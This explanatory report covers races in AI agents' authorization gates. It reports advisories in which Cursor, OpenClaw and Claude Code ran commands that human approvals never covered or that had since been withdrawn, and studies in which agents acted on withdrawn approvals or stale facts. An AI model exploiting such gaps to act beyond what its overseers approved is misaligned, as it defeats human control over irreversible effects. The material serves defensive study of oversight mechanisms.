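# Authorization gates for AI agents when state races, policies change or actions only partly complete

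## What is an authorization gate, and what does it assume about time?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions such as sending an email, changing a file, moving money or putting a new version of a program on a server. An authorization gate is a check outside the model that allows, denies or holds an action the agent proposes. A gate can be a set of written rules that a program evaluates, a person who clicks "approve", or a permission check inside the service that makes the change. Organizations use gates because a model can misread a request or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and a gate can still stop the resulting action.

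A gate checks an action before it takes effect, and the world can change in between. Designers of databases and operating systems have dealt with this problem for decades.

### How an agent acts

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person. In the post's example, a user wants to file receipts from a business trip. Anthropic's model Claude transcribes each receipt photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before it tries again.

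In each round of that loop, the model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names an operation and its details, such as submitting a hotel expense of 240 dollars. A runtime, the program that surrounds the model, reads the tool call and sends a matching request to a service, here the expense system. The service then makes a lasting change to the ledger, called the effect. Until the effect happens, the runtime can drop the request and leave the ledger unchanged.

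Few tool calls appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Claude's API and had Claude rate them. Claude judged that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, typically actions like sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is usually easy to undo. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

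### Where gates sit

The first gate is often a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules, such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar. As Tallam (2026) describes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, such an engine checks whether a principal (the user or program behind the request) may perform a particular action on a particular resource. It evaluates each request separately and returns allow or deny. Tallam argues that this design works less well for agents, because a person may delegate to a planning agent that delegates to another agent, and because a series of permitted actions can have a combined effect that nobody permitted.

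A second kind of gate is the human approval prompt. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. People apply this gate unevenly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement, so the results probably make the replacement look somewhat better than it is. The drop in refusals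 over a session is harder to explain by these limitations.

That replacement uses several gates in sequence. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, fixed rules first allow tools that cannot change anything and anything the user has chosen to allow. Edits inside the project folder also pass. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model call that evaluates the action before it runs. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the runtime stops and asks the user.

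Many companies let AI act without a person's review. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half said their teams' AI can work within set rules with nobody routinely checking it, or can complete a process without a person's sign-off. These managers were describing their own teams, and the survey covered everything from chatbots to process automation. It measures how common this permission is, but not how many effects go unreviewed.

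The last gate is in the service that carries out the action. For example, a package registry, the public store from which programmers download software, checks that a publishing request carries the credentials of someone entitled to publish. A policy engine or human reviewer only returns a decision, but the enforcing service makes the effect lasting and can check authority as it does so.

Tallam builds this separation into an architecture, with one "reasoning plane" that decides and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) that carry out the decision. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a simpler arrangement as common, in which the policy engine evaluates the facts that arrive with the request and returns its decision to the agent's software, and a service applies the effect afterwards. The separation lets a company read, test and revise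 its rules without changing every service's code. But the service then acts on an answer based on facts that may have been gathered elsewhere and some time earlier.

### One release, five moments

Suppose an agent must publish a new release of a software library. The times and build number in the example timeline below are invented.

| Moment | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 10:00:00 | The agent reads that build 512 has passed its tests and that no release freeze is in force. |
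| Decision | 10:00:30 | The policy engine evaluates the release rules against those facts and returns "allow, once a release manager approves". |
| Approval | 13:10:00 | The release manager opens the request and approves it. |
| Dispatch | 13:10:05 | The runtime sends the publishing request to the package registry. |
| Effect | 13:10:07 | The registry makes the release public. |

The manager's click creates a grant, a recorded permission for a specific effect, in this case publishing build 512 to this registry. The commit point, the last moment at which the registry can still withhold the release, comes shortly before 13:10:07. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the same boundary for agents' actions in general. After the commit point, the registry can take the release down, but anyone who has already downloaded it still has it.

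Nobody rereads the facts from ten o'clock, so the sequence is safe only if what was true at the decision is still true when the action takes effect, more than three hours later. This condition follows from the order of the steps and isn't stated anywhere in the code.

How much timing matters depends on the rule. Peng contrasts two rules for money transfers. One denies any transfer above 10 credits. It depends only on the request, so the same request gets the same answer at any time. The other adds the transfer to what the team has spent in the past 24 hours and compares the sum with a limit. This rule uses policy state, the changing facts on which a policy depends, so its answer can go out of date even if the request stays the same. In the release example, a limit on package size would be the first kind of rule, and a ban on publishing during a freeze would be the second.

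Gates also differ in how much of the current state they receive. The Claude Code classifier, as Anthropic first described it, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removes the tools' outputs so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot sway the verdict, but this also leaves the classifier without the facts that the agent read. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving the classifier current facts for certain actions, such as the status of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

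The assumption can break in three ways:

- The facts move: a late test fails at noon, or the manager withdraws the approval, and the registry publishes build 512 anyway.
- The rules move: while the request waits, the company adopts a new policy version (an identified edition of the rules themselves) that demands two approvers.
- Only some steps finish: the registry publishes the release, but the agent's next call, which should withdraw the faulty older release, fails.

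Santos-Grueiro describes a change in the facts that a careful engineer could easily miss. An agent prepares a deployment, and the owner then revokes its only approval. The software, destination and specification stay the same. If a service checks only whether the software has changed, the check passes as designed, and the service deploys the software without approval and reports success.

This is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two overlapping activities happens first. If the revocation reaches the right system at 13:10:04, something might still stop the release, but at 13:10:08 it is too late. A race between checking something and using it is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, and public vulnerability records contain many examples.

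Checking again just before dispatch narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Closing it requires the check and the effect to be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between them. Databases offer a simple form of this, a write that goes through only if stated conditions hold at that instant. If the registry checked authority and published in one atomic step, a revocation recorded in the registry itself would come either before publication, and the registry would refuse the release, or after it, and the release would have been authorized when it went out. Half-finished sequences need other tools, such as two-phase commit and sagas, which database researchers developed for transactions with many parts.

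### Why agents widen the gap

Ordinary programs also check before they act, and they have the same races. With agents, the interval between the check and the action is longer, and more can happen in it.

The model's own reasoning takes time. In Anthropic's measurements, a typical Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.19 milliseconds for a PostgreSQL write that tests its own safety conditions, so the typical turn lasts over 200,000 times as long. The comparison is loose, since one turn can contain many reads and writes and the wait between any particular pair is shorter. Even so, if an agent reads a fact early in a long turn and acts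 on it at the end, other people and programs have plenty of time to change it.

Human review adds far more delay, since an approval request waits while the reviewer is in a meeting or asleep. Peng points out that other operations can use up the budget or the stock in the meantime, so a decision that was right when the request went out may be wrong by the time the answer comes back.

Asking people for permission less often tends to leave more time between approval and action. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews the whole plan before anything happens. Users review plans more carefully, rejecting 39% of them compared with 3% of single permission requests. But they approve the plan before any step runs, and the last step may run much later. A standing permission is older still. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't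 ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. No prompt design in these products entirely avoids the trade-off between careful review and recent approval.

Agents may also work in parallel. Claude Code can hand parts of a task to subagents that run at the same time, and a company may have separate agents issuing refunds, reserving stock and renting cloud computers out of the same budgets. Each agent's reading of the shared total goes out of date whenever another agent spends. Zheng and colleagues point out that a replica, a second copy of a database kept for speed, can lag behind the original, so the agent's information is already old when it arrives. They add that a response can time out after the service has made the change, so the agent sees a failure even though the change succeeded.

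When the budget, the rules and the account all sit in one database, a programmer can put the check and the payment into a single transaction. Peng treats this as a sound solution whose main drawback is that it buries the policy in program code. But an agent's tools often belong to several companies, and the relevant facts are scattered among them. In Santos-Grueiro's account, an approval service records whether a grant is still live, a resource service records the current version of the thing to be changed, and an orchestrator (the program that coordinates several agents) tracks whether this branch of the work should still proceed. Each can give a true and current answer, but none has enough information to determine whether the action as a whole has authority. In the release example, the registry can lock its own records while it publishes, but it cannot stop the release manager from withdrawing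 the approval in another company's system during those two seconds.

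## What do vulnerability records show about checks that go out of date?

When a software maker fixes a security flaw, it usually publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the repair. Many advisories concern checks that were correct when made but out of date by the time the program acted. Recent advisories for AI agents also include a similar-looking failure in which nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval never covered the action that ran.

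### The file race

The classic case comes from Unix, where some programs run with the full powers of the administrator, called root, even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user has named. It first checks whether the user may write to that file, then opens it and writes. If someone makes the name point to a different file between the check and the opening, the program writes to a file it never checked, which could be the system's password file.

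*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) sets out two conditions for such an attack. The program must leave an interval between the check and the action, and someone untrusted must be able to change the checked fact during it. If only the administrator can alter the file's directory, the interval is harmless. An agent's project folder is much less protected, since colleagues, downloaded code and the agent itself may all be able to change it.

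Bishop and Dilger also built a prototype tool that searches a program's source code for these intervals. It flagged 24 candidates in sendmail, a mail program that attackers had repeatedly broken into. The tool could not determine which were dangerous, because that depends on each system's file permissions, so a person had to examine them. The analysis uncovered a previously unknown race.

*TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) lists 224 pairs of Linux file operations that can produce this kind of race. The list covers implicit checks as well as explicit ones. For example, a program that deletes a file and then creates a new one with the same name assumes that the name is still free. Wei and Pu found 20 advisories about such flaws from 2000 to 2004 by CERT, which publishes security warnings. In 11 of them, an attacker could gain root access. They also monitored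 about 130 common Linux programs and found five more potential vulnerabilities. Because the risky pairs are ordinary ways of working with files, Wei and Pu concluded that bad programming habits were not the cause.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, lists this flaw as CWE-367. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as a flaw in which a product checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the result. In October 2026, GCVE's page of the same title, in a public vulnerability database, listed 1,408 records under this number. The database combines records from several sources, so it may count some flaws twice. The total probably leaves out many more, since MITRE notes that people seldom report races that don't involve file links, although such races are likely in code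 written to be secure.

### Holding the object instead of its name

One standard repair is to look up the file name only once. When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system returns a file descriptor, which is a direct reference to the file. Bishop and Dilger explain that another program can make the name point somewhere else but cannot redirect the descriptor. A program that opens the file first, then checks and writes through the descriptor, therefore checks the same file it writes to.

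A descriptor guarantees only that the file is the same one. Someone may still change its contents, so when the contents matter, as in a script or a configuration file, the program needs to check and use its own copy. A flaw from August 2026 in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, is an example. According to GCVE, Zephyr's core checked a message from an application while the message was still in memory that the application could alter. The repaired version first copies the message into protected memory, then checks and uses the copy.

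Software that downloads its inputs can ensure that it loads the same content it checked by requesting an exact version. Diffusers, a library for running image-generating and similar AI models, refuses to run custom code from a model's online repository unless the user has agreed to it. In the flawed versions, the library downloaded a small configuration file, checked it for custom code, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a second request. Each request fetched the newest revision at that moment, so the library could check one revision and load another. GCVE lists version 0.38.0 as the first fixed release. Users who had requested a specific commit (a permanent identifier for one revision) were not affected, because both requests returned the same content.

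### Joining the check to the action

A program can't rely on a fixed copy of some facts, such as whether someone has already used a single-use code, because it needs their current state. The standard fix for these cases is to make the check and the action atomic.

A July 2026 security advisory, GHSA-7w99-5wm4-3g79, describes a vulnerability in Better Auth, a library that web developers use for logins and permissions. The library supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on an account held elsewhere. After the user consents, the application receives an authorization code and exchanges it for access tokens, the credentials it uses from then on. The standard requires each code to work only once, which makes it a single-use grant.

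According to the advisory as GCVE reproduces it, Better Auth looked up the code's record, deleted the record and then issued the tokens. If two requests with the same code arrived together, both could find the record before either deletion finished, and each would receive its own working set of tokens. The delete function also discarded the count of deleted records, so Better Auth could not detect, when handling the slower request, that another had already claimed the code.

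Version 1.6.11 replaces the two steps with one database operation that deletes the record and returns its contents. Only the first request receives the contents and gets its tokens, and Better Auth refuses any other request. The same find-then-delete pattern appeared in 20 other places in the library, so the maintainers put the fix in a shared function and switched the riskiest of those places to it in the same release.

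A related flaw in the same library had defeated a safeguard intended for this situation. Applications can use a longer-lived credential, the refresh token, to obtain new access tokens. Better Auth had code to detect reuse of an old refresh token. According to GitLab's *OAuth refresh-token rotation forks the token family on concurrent redemption* (2026), this check worked only if the database already marked the token as revoked when the request read it. Two simultaneous requests could both read the token before either revocation finished, so neither was detected as reuse.

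An atomic write can still apply an outdated decision if the check is not part of the write. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an automated system emptied the network address record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

The system has two parts. A planner regularly produces a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three independent programs, called enactors, apply these plans to DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Before an enactor begins, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of October 19, events unfolded in this order:

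1. One enactor's check passed, but it then met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second enactor started a clean-up process that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first enactor finally reached DynamoDB's regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
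5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses for the region disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to intervene. They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other services were affected until the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after the start.

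Each enactor made its updates in transactions, so two enactors could not leave an address with a mixture of two plans. But each enactor checked whether its plan was newer outside the transaction, and the result was out of date by the time of the write. Making the write conditional on the plan still being newer would have blocked the old plan. AWS turned the automation off worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protections before turning it back on, but did not say how. Vulnerability databases collect security flaws, so accidents like this one, which involved no attack, would not normally appear in them. The databases are therefore a poor guide to how often checks go out of date in ordinary operation.

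### Checking again before acting

The remaining repair, repeating the check just before acting, is the easiest to add but only shortens the interval between check and action. MITRE recommends shortening that interval when a program can't make the operations atomic, but warns that this "will not fix the problem", although it makes attacks harder. MITRE also suggests taking a lock before the check, so that nobody can change the resource until the action is over. A lock suits a database write that takes milliseconds, but one held for the release manager's three-hour delay in the earlier example would block everyone else who needed the same records.

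MITRE also suggests checking the resource afterward to confirm that the action went as intended. This can reveal a mistake in time to reverse it, if the effect is reversible. For a payment or a sent message, the check can only show what went wrong.

### Approvals that outlived a change

Santos-Grueiro looked for the same failures in AI agents and collected 17 advisories for fixed vulnerabilities in the programming tools Cursor and Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its users' machines. The vendor's advisory or the CVE record (an entry in the standard public list of vulnerabilities) had to name a fixed version. It also had to describe a permission, such as an approval, a list of allowed commands or an operator's policy, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. Santos-Grueiro set these rules before reading the advisories. The rules excluded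 errors in interpreting commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories that were open to different readings.

In five of the 17 cases, the facts behind an "allow" decision changed before the system acted on it. This is called stale authorization.

| Product | What someone approved | What ran | What the fix checks |
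|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | The entry's command, edited later | A changed entry needs a new approval |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The same command with a rewritten script | The script matches the approved copy |
| OpenClaw | A command | A different program with the same name, after a change to the list of folders that the system searches for programs | The name still leads to the approved program |
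| OpenClaw | A working directory | A command in another directory, after someone redirected a link | The working directory is not a link |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The same action, after the operator tightened the policy | The current policy allows the action when it leaves the queue |

The Cursor case involves MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A configuration file lists the command that starts each tool server, and Cursor required the user's approval before using a server. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) reports that versions up to 1.2.4 did not require new approval if the command changed later. Anyone with write access to a shared project could therefore replace a harmless command that a colleague had approved, and Cursor would run the new one without warning.

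The security firm Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29. Check Point Research tested that version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now brings up an approval prompt. This strict comparison is simple and hard to get around. But it also produces prompts about changes that don't matter, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts.

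OpenClaw's script flaw took longer to repair. GCVE's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) explains that an approval covered the text of a command but not the contents of the script it ran. Someone could rewrite the script after the approval, and OpenClaw would run the new contents because the command still matched. The maintainers' first repair, on March 7, 2026, recorded the contents of scripts for the shell and a few other languages. In a review the next day, they found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. A second repair followed on March 9 and shipped in version 2026.3.8. OpenClaw now also records these scripts' contents at approval and refuses to run any that have changed since.

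GCVE's record describes this repair as complete, but only for the programs it covered. On March 13, GitLab's *Unrecognized script runners could bypass system.run approval integrity* (2026) reported the same problem for scripts run through several other programs. A repair based on a list of known programs leaves the problem in place for every program not on the list. The safer default is to refuse a command whenever the gate can't determine which file it will run, though this also blocks some legitimate work.

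In the queue case, an operator tightened the policy while an action was waiting, and OpenClaw carried out the action under the old rules. Neither the command nor any file had changed. With the fix, OpenClaw checks the current policy when its central program sends the action to the device that will perform it. Santos-Grueiro points out that this check still happens before the device acts. The fix therefore shortens the interval during which the policy can change, but doesn't eliminate it.

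Attackers have much longer to act in these cases than in the old file races. Wei and Pu measured windows of milliseconds and described the attacks as hard to carry out because the attacker had to act at exactly the right moment. Cursor's approval stayed in force indefinitely, so an attacker could change the command at any time. The public records for the Cursor flaw and the OpenClaw script flaw both rate attack complexity as low. MITRE's advice to shorten the interval between check and use would help little with approvals that last for days or weeks, unless the approvals also expired.

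### Approvals that never matched

In the other 12 advisories, nothing had to change, because the product carried out something the approval had never covered. This happened in several ways.

Some approval prompts didn't show the user the full command. Cursor's installation dialog omitted the command's arguments, which determine what it does. OpenClaw's approval text also left out some arguments. Both vendors fixed this by displaying the whole command.

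Other approvals were too broad when OpenClaw saved them. If a user chose "Allow Always" for one command, OpenClaw saved the program but not the arguments, so the permission also covered other uses of that program. Another saved approval omitted the directory where the user had allowed the command to run, and a third omitted the device to which the user had allowed a file transfer. Later versions store these details. For wrapped commands, in which one program starts another, the saved permission did not identify the inner program, so it could cover a different one.

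In several cases the product approved one request and executed a different one. OpenClaw could accept a run for one device and perform it on another, or run an approved request with different environment settings, which can change what a program does. The fixes compare the request about to run with the approved one, including its arguments, directory and settings where these matter.

Claude Code's two advisories resemble the Unix problem of names and objects, except that the name led to the wrong object from the start. In the first, a user approved a plugin at a specific commit, but Claude Code could load the newest revision of a branch with the same name as the commit. The fix confirms that the downloaded commit is the approved one. In the second, Claude Code ran hooks (commands that start automatically at certain events) from one folder because the user had trusted a different one.

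If nothing had changed after approval, the five stale approvals would have caused no harm, but the 12 mismatches would still have happened. The two groups therefore need different repairs. Rereading an approval that omits the action's arguments doesn't help, because the record remains incomplete. Even an approval that describes every detail of an action is useless once the owner withdraws it, so the system has to check whether it is still in force.

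The groups are less distinct than the counts suggest. If Cursor had stored the full command with the approval and compared it each time, a later edit would have shown up as a mismatch. A fuller record can therefore turn some stale approvals into mismatches that a program can detect, but not when the change is to the policy or the approval itself. For example, a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, let users rerun a build whose script was unchanged but had lost its approval. Santos-Grueiro tested the versions before and after the repair, and only the repaired one blocked the rerun.

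More detailed records can also introduce new errors. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift* (2026) describes a change meant to strengthen OpenClaw's approvals. The new code rewrote certain commands before running them and changed their meaning, so OpenClaw could show the user one command and run a different local script. This advisory is not among the 17, but it describes the same kind of mismatch. A gate that translates a request after approval has to compare the translated version with what was approved, because the translated version is what will run.

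### What the labels and counts can support

The vendors labelled four of the five stale cases CWE-367 and none of the 12 mismatches. GCVE lists the fifth stale case, the Cursor flaw, under CWE-78, which covers commands that an attacker can tamper with. The labels are accurate as far as they go, since a mismatch with no intervening change isn't a race. But a search of the public records for CWE-367 to study failures of agent approval would find only four of these 17 cases. The total of 1,408 records is also a poor measure of such failures, because it leaves out most of the sample.

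Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor and two concern Claude Code. OpenClaw may have weaker approvals than the others, or researchers may have examined it more closely and its maintainers may publish more of what they find. It is unclear from the advisories which explanation is right. They also include only flaws that someone discovered, reported and fixed. Santos-Grueiro does not estimate a general failure rate from them, and the ratio of 12 to five may not be typical of agents.

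Sorting the advisories also required judgment, so a different reader might end up with a slightly different list. Santos-Grueiro had an AI agent independently apply the selection rules to the 17 included advisories and the four excluded ones, and it agreed with the original sorting on 18 of the 21. The agent also classified what the fix checks for 12 advisories and agreed on 11, differing only on the Cursor case of the edited command. The exact numbers don't affect the main result, which is that vendors of three widely different agent products have confirmed and fixed cases in which an approval did not cover what ran.

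### What approval code does when the tool runs

Many developers use a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and a way to pause for a person's approval, instead of writing their own approval system. Santos-Grueiro read the code and documentation of several frameworks on October 11, 2026, to see what they check after a person approves an action. These projects change quickly, so the findings may not hold for other versions.

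| Software | Version | What it does with an approval |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's human-in-the-loop component | 1.4.4 | Matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, then runs the approved calls |
| OpenHands SDK | 1.47.0 | Runs every waiting action once the user confirms |
| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | Keeps a completed approval with no expiry and no way to withdraw it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python | 0.23.1 | Looks up a decision tied to the identifier of the call and a fingerprint of its arguments |

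Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks the approval policy or any outside facts when the tool runs. If the release manager in the earlier example withdrew the approval in another system before then, neither framework would detect it. Matching decisions to waiting calls by position also assumes that the two lists are still in the same order.

OpenAI's design uses a fingerprint to tie each decision to one call with particular arguments. If the arguments change after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the decision doesn't apply. This addresses cases where a product ran a command with different arguments, but not changes outside the request. In OpenClaw's script flaw, for instance, the attack changed only the file, not the arguments, so a fingerprint of the arguments alone would still have matched.

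According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when the tool opens the file, which is the old Unix repair applied to an agent. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to, so a developer can't tell from it whether a changed argument or file would require a new approval. Santos-Grueiro judges that the checks in OpenAI's SDK and in Claude Code each cover one condition for one kind of tool.

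These gaps are not necessarily vulnerabilities. The developers of a general framework cannot know that a particular release depends on a test result, a freeze and a manager's consent, all recorded in different systems, so they can reasonably leave such checks to the application. LangChain documents a point in its code where an application can add a check before each tool call. The enforcing service may also check authority itself and refuse a stale request, whatever the framework does. The danger is that an application developer may assume the framework's approval step covers the whole period until the action takes effect, when it covers only the moment when the person clicked.

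The 17 advisories also leave out at least some known authorization problems. Santos-Grueiro found these during the same analysis and reported them to the maintainers, but the reports remain private.

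## Do agents notice when an approval or a fact changes under them?

If neither the framework nor the enforcing service rechecks authority, only the agent can catch a change before the action takes effect, by rereading the facts or heeding a warning. Researchers began testing agents on this in 2025. The results depend heavily on whether information about the change reaches the model before it sends its last request.

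### Tasks that rely on an earlier reading

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of TOCTOU races in AI agents. Its test set, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of the 66 tasks from AgentDojo that require at least two tool calls. AgentDojo is a test environment in which an agent works with simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office files. Lilienthal and Hong examined the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

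The labels depend on what the calls read and in what order, so the count measures how common the pattern is in office work, not how often the facts change in between or whether an agent would notice.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The simplest defence rewrites the user's request to discourage the agent from checking first and acting later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because most requests spelled out the steps and left little room for another plan.

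Another defence is a monitor that halts a call and alerts the user when the agent is about to complete a pair of calls that could form a risky check and use. GPT-4o lists these pairs in advance from the tool descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable tasks from their reference sequences of calls, but only 14% from the agent's own plans. It doesn't use the user's request, although the risk often depends on it. For example, reading a calendar and then sending an email is a race only if the email relies on what the calendar showed.

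Tool fusing merges a risky pair of tools into one, which makes both calls without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three tasks out of 66. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand. It is close to the share the monitor would flag if it caught 14% of those plans, so the figures may count only the races that the monitor detected.

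Another program can still change the record in the gap between the fused calls, although Lilienthal and Hong describe them as atomic. At 0.19 milliseconds per write, the PostgreSQL figure cited earlier, a database could make more than 300 changes in 0.07 seconds. The remaining risk depends on how quickly the facts change. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compared five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of safety verdicts would have been different, depending on the system.

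### Pages that change before the click

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only one other paper on these races, a study of agents that use a web browser. These agents capture the page, send it to the model, and click or type once the model has chosen an action. Desktop agents work in much the same way, and *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observing the screen and acting over ten tasks. An agent that doesn't look again before acting can't notice a pop-up that appears in that time, though a person usually would.

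In the browser study, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten popular open-source agents. They built nine pages that change at a set time and added five cases on real sites, including Amazon, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets. The changes were of three kinds:

- The layout changes. For example, a subscription pop-up covers the button that the agent has decided to press.
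- The data change. For example, the user allows a ticket purchase up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is thinking.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, select page elements directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates, so layout changes didn't mislead them. They still failed in the remaining nine cases.

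Jiang and colleagues designed their pages to change while the model was thinking, so these results show that the agents are susceptible to such changes, but not how often they fail in normal use. Some of the real-site cases are also very strict. An agent asked for Apple's share price fails if the price on the page has changed by the time it answers, and a person reading the price aloud might fail too.

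Jiang and colleagues then added defences to OpenAI's sample browser agent, which had failed every case. They ran each case ten times and counted a case as failed if any run went wrong. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no measurable difference, since the model still chose its action from the old view of the page. They also tried a program that logs changes to the page while the model is choosing its action. The program checks the log just before the click and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, none of the 14 cases failed.

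About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click, and browsers offer no general way to combine them into one step. When Jiang and colleagues timed page changes to fall into this gap, they succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with one method and three of 1,000 with another. The check can also raise false alarms on pages that refresh their advertisements. It detects only changes that reach the page, so it misses a price increase on the seller's server if the page still displays the old price.

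Watching the screen continuously helps somewhat. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) added a small model that monitors the screen while the main model thinks. The software can then interrupt the main model when a dialog or an error appears, or cancel an action whose target has disappeared. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%.

A newer observation can help an agent even if it responds no faster. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had an agent click a moving balloon and kept the response time the same while varying which image supplied the position. At higher speeds, clicks always missed when aimed at the balloon's original position and always hit when aimed at its latest observed position. Restarting the model with a new image could make things worse, because the balloon moved again while the model was processing it.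 But correcting the position works only if clicking the balloon is still the right action. When a trading signal reversed during a run, the agent needed a new decision. It also needs one when an approval is withdrawn, because adjusting the target doesn't make the action permissible again.

### Facts the agent could have read again

Agents doing office work also face changes to records they have already read and closed. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) let an agent read a value, then changed it in the application's database without announcing the change. The agent could have reread the updated record at any time.

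In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of the session changes after the agent has seen it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. When the page showed a reminder to check, with a link to the record, the agent succeeded in 2 of 16 runs and followed the link in only one. When the page showed the new location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

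The same model was far more careful when it approved insurance claims under a reimbursement limit that changed partway through. In all ten runs where the approval page displayed nothing extra, it reread the policy and approved the right amount. One likely reason is that the claims instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions did not. On the same claims, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs when the page displayed nothing extra and in 9 of 10 when it displayed the current policy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10.

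These samples are small. The benefit of showing the new clinic location is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but Sonnet's gain is significant only before the correction, and Gemini's is not significant either way. The models also ran in different set-ups, so their results can't be used to rank them. The two Opus results suggest that whether a model rereads a fact depends heavily on the task and its wording.

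Rereading the current state isn't always enough. Across 940 responses in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents reliably checked the clock when the prompt gave no date, but often still described past appointments as upcoming. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that many failed to allow for the time that had passed between messages. Some relied on old results, and others repeated tool calls needlessly.

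### Approvals withdrawn during a task

An agent may have no tool that would reveal a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro studied this with five models and 18 tasks that each make a lasting change on a local service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held. After the service answered the agent's first request to prepare or write the change, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on.

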